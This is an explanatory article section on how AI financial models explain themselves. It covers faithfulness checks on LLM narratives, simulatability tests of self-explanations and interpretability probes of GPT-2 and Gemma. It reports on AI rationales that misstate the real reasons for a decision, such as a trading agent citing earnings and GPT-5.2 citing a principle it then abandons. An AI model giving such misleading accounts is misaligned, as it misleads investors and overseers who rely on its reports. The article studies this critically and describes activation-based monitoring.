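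*Reasoning Externalization* (September 2026) mainly deals with misreporting. The researchers trained a model made of decision trees to predict US stocks' next-month returns from 30 features. For each month, they averaged each feature's absolute SHAP values across all stocks, then divided by the sum of the averages for all features to get that feature's share of importance. In the example model, the averages were 0.80 for revisions and 0.32 for momentum, so revisions' share would be 71 percent.

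A language model then received the forecast, its SHAP scores and the last six months of these shares. It had to write a narrative and also list each factual claim in a fixed format, with a reference to the evidence for it. Software checked the list:

faithfulness = claims that cite permitted evidence and match it ÷ all factual claims

The researchers varied how much of the work ordinary software did beforehand. The table gives percentages for the largest language model they tested, Qwen3-32B.

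| What the language model received | Faithful claims | Correct trends | Correct comparisons between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of raw shares | 69.6 | 34.0 | 52.5 |
| The same, plus calculated changes and trends | 90.3 | 99.0 | 57.3 |
| The same, plus a list of which features overtook which | 99.6 | 93.1 | 100 |

With only the raw numbers, about three in ten claims failed the check. The 34 percent failure rate for trends may be too high, because the software marks a narrative as wrong if it reports the change in a different form than expected. In a later check of 800 narratives, all 158 apparent failures had this cause.

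Faithfulness improved because the language model had less to work out. By the last row, software has done the arithmetic and comparisons, and the language model mostly has to copy the results. A fixed template could do that without errors. When Claude Opus 5 graded 400 narratives of this kind, it gave them 4.9 out of 5 for staying within the evidence but only 2.0 for combining the evidence into an interpretation. Two smaller models from other developers produced output in the required format only about half the time, so the results mainly apply to the Qwen3 family.

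The software also checks only the list of claims, so a cause mentioned in the prose but not in the list would go unchecked. The high grade for staying within the evidence suggests that this was rare, although another language model assigned that grade. The shares also have no sign, so "Momentum has become more important" could mean that momentum is raising forecasts, lowering them, or doing both for different stocks.

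Ten people with an interest in investing rated some of the narratives. They gave a higher average rating to a version that also described past periods when the shares had changed in a similar way, and what the market did next (3.6 out of 5, against 3.2 without the history). With only 20 ratings of each version, the difference could be due to chance. The higher rating is still slightly worrying, because the history contained almost no information. When the researchers used the chosen periods to predict the next month's average return, the predictions were off by 4.00 percentage points on average, compared with 4.04 for periods picked at random.

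### A well-grounded summary of a bad prediction

A narration can pass every check of this kind and still accompany a forecast that nobody should use. Karaoglu and Gowda (2026), in *Can News Predict the Market?*, built a system that collects news about a company and gives more weight to recent articles and to events whose effects should fall within the forecast period. A language model then classifies each article as bullish, bearish or neutral. The system uses the weighted total to predict whether the share price will rise, fall or stay about the same over 1 to 31 days.

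A second language model summarises the evidence and is instructed to use only the articles and scores it receives. Karaoglu and Gowda ran it five times on each of 30 cases. An automatic check found no unsupported statements in the 150 summaries, and the five summaries of each case were nearly identical in content.

An investor would have received a stable and accurate summary of the news, but the predictions that came with it were right in 37.5 percent of 192 test cases. Always predicting "about the same" would have been right in 48.4 percent. Four other language models in the same role scored between 30 and 38 percent. The models could recognise bad news in individual sentences, but the system identified only 9 of the 38 falls in price.

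The system also rates the quality of its evidence. It lowers the rating if, for example, removing a few articles would change the prediction, or if most of the articles come from one source. Predictions whose evidence was rated high were right 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for medium and 26.3 percent for low. Karaoglu and Gowda conclude that the ratings separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones, and that the system is more useful for organising evidence than for forecasting.

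The second point seems right, but the first may be too generous. The published scores imply that 47 of 88 predictions of "about the same" were right, but only 25 of 104 predictions of a rise or fall. If the high ratings went mostly to predictions of "about the same", the ratings would look informative even if they measured nothing about the evidence. Comparing ratings within each kind of prediction would settle this, but even the high-rated predictions barely beat the constant guess.

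### When a language model explains its own recommendation

The reasons a trading agent gives for an order may not be the ones that led to it. For instance, the agent might buy a stock because it appeared on a list of the day's biggest gainers, then cite the company's strong earnings.

Some researchers test self-explanations by planting a misleading hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions it. This test becomes less informative as models improve, because they follow such hints less often. A newer approach measures simulatability, which is how well the explanation helps a reader predict what the model would do on changed inputs. Like a replay, it uses altered inputs, but it tests the explanation instead of the decision.

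Suppose a language model decides exactly as the example formula does, and it buys the stock with R = 1 and M = 1. It explains, "Analysts have raised their forecasts." From this, a reader would probably guess that the model would still buy if momentum were average, but it would not. The rationale "Analysts have raised their forecasts, and the purchase depends on the rising price confirming them" would lead to the right guess.

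The test has four steps. The model answers a question and explains its answer. A predictor, which can be a person or another language model, sees the question and the answer and guesses how the model would answer a changed question. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation. Finally, the model answers the changed question, which shows whether the guesses were right. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the result as

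normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If people predict correctly 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 percent, which means the explanations removed 30 percent of the errors. A gain of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means they misled people.

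### What the simulatability tests found

Mayne and colleagues report the most favourable results. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, and used five language models as predictors. The two questions in each pair described similar cases that differed in at most two features. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees who might quit, income, a bank's marketing campaign results, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The bank data comes closest to finance, but none of the questions was about an investment.

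Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalised gains ranging from 11 to 37 percent. The gain also varied by subject, from 6 percent for the moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diabetes.

But depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A rationale such as "this fund avoids companies with heavy debt" could mislead an investor in the same way if the model ignores debt when it considers the next company.

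Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The normalised gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points for the other families. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks. The difference is consistent but small, since an outsider's account of why a sensible model would give that answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

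Most models probably agree on which symptoms suggest heart disease, so another model's reasons are a good guide to a model's predictions. Models may agree much less about which stocks to buy, and then a reader would depend more on the small part of the explanation that only the model itself can supply. Trading agents can also be very inconsistent, and variation from run to run limits how well any explanation can predict a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor could reach a normalised gain of only 78 percent for Qwen3-32B.

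In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that a model's explanations improved people's predictions of its behavior much less than they improved language models' predictions. The test used yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and a changed version might ask about a sports car. Explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

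After seeing the explanations, the 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers with 63.4 percent accuracy, up from 61.4 percent. This is a normalised gain of about 5 percent, or 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be luck. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. In some cases, a participant abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail in the explanation. The more important finding for investors is that people became much more confident but hardly any more accurate, although Hong and Roth describe the human result as an improvement. This is also a reason for caution about the results of Mayne and colleagues, whose predictors were all language models.

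*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same two researchers (Hong and Roth, 2026), compares kinds of explanation. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted how each would answer another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

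| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

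An attribution method found the influential sentences and words by altering the passage and seeing how the answer changed. Quoting an influential sentence in a stiff template helped far more than having a language model reword the selected evidence more smoothly. Firms therefore have good reason to show investors the actual evidence, such as "analysts raised their profit forecasts by 8 percent in May", alongside any fluent summary.

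Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its value came from what it revealed about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama's own answers and 18.2 on average when it was predicting the other two models' answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit had little to do with how Llama in particular made its decision. In an earlier result for the yes-or-no questions, however, step-by-step reasoning was no better than a justification written afterwards. How much an explanation helps evidently depends on the task, so it is risky to assume that any of these figures would hold for stock picking.

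A fund could find out by running the test on its own system. It would need stored decisions, the rationales that came with them and some altered inputs, and its own analysts should make the predictions. Even an excellent result would show only that the rationales describe the model, not that its reasons for investing are good. For example, a model that bought every company whose name begins with A would get a perfect score if its rationales stated that rule.

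### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to avoid relying on the model's own account. It examines a neural network's activations, the numbers the network calculates as it turns input text into output text, and tries to work out what they represent. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two quantitative analysts at Barclays, presented this approach to a professional finance audience in September. The open version of the paper (May 2025) describes the experiments.

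Tatsat and Shater gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the unfinished sentence "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely". The model processes text in a series of layers, and they applied its final prediction step to the activations at each layer to see which word it would have predicted if it had stopped there. "Fall" scored higher than "rise" in the early layers and lower from about the middle onwards.

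They also ran pairs of financial sentences through GPT-2, one correct and one altered to be wrong, and copied activations from the correct version into the altered one. If this made the right word more likely, the part of the network those activations came from had contributed to predicting it. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words influence the next one, and a few heads in the later layers accounted for most of the effect.

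These experiments show where GPT-2 computes the conventional ending of a sentence. They don't show that it can predict which company's shares will rise, and none of them involved a request for an investment recommendation.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one is usually involved in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It converts a list of activations x into a longer list h in which most entries are zero, then rebuilds the original from it:

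h = ReLU(W₁x + b)

x′ = W₂h

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constant b to minimise

the sum of squared differences between x and x′ + α × the sum of the entries of h

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Ideally, each entry then represents one concept. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, Tatsat and Shater used an autoencoder with 16,384 entries, and entry 471 appeared to represent credit risk.

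The researchers then artificially raised entry 471 while the model rated statements about companies' finances on a five-step scale from very positive to very negative. The number of very positive statements it rated correctly rose from 654 to 953, and its accuracy improved in the other categories too. This is a better kind of evidence than a written rationale because the researchers changed something inside the model and observed the effect. Raising an unrelated entry by the same amount would show whether the credit-risk concept specifically was responsible.

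The concepts still need names, and a language model supplies them. Tatsat and Shater raised one entry at a time, asked the model to define the word "X", and used its answer as the label. One of their two example labels for finance-related concepts begins "To give, yield, or produce", which applies equally well outside finance. A firm that reports "the credit-risk concept was active" therefore again relies partly on a written rationale.

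Other work is moving towards larger models and real forecasts. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) cites SAE-FiRE, a system that uses similar methods to improve predictions of earnings surprises from financial documents. Tatsat and Shater also trained a decision tree to predict price movements from the concepts active in news headlines. The result was another feature-importance chart, with the usual limits. It showed that the tree relied on concepts such as financial terms, stock ticker symbols and place names.

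Suppose a trading agent rejects a company while the model's credit-risk concept is strongly active. The firm can infer that the model was probably processing something about credit, but not how much debt would have been acceptable, whether the debt figure was correct, or whether companies with that much debt tend to be bad investments. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge much of this, writing that finding an important part of the network doesn't always show how an input such as volatility affected the decision, that analysing large models by hand is infeasible, and that no benchmark exists for judging such explanations in finance.

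Monitoring is a more realistic use for now. In a follow-up about AI agents, also called *Beyond the Black Box* (May 2026), Tatsat and Shater read a model's activations just before it acts to infer whether it needs an outside tool and how risky its next step is. They intend this to supplement ordinary testing. A broker could use such a signal to hold a suspicious order until a person has looked at it. This requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.
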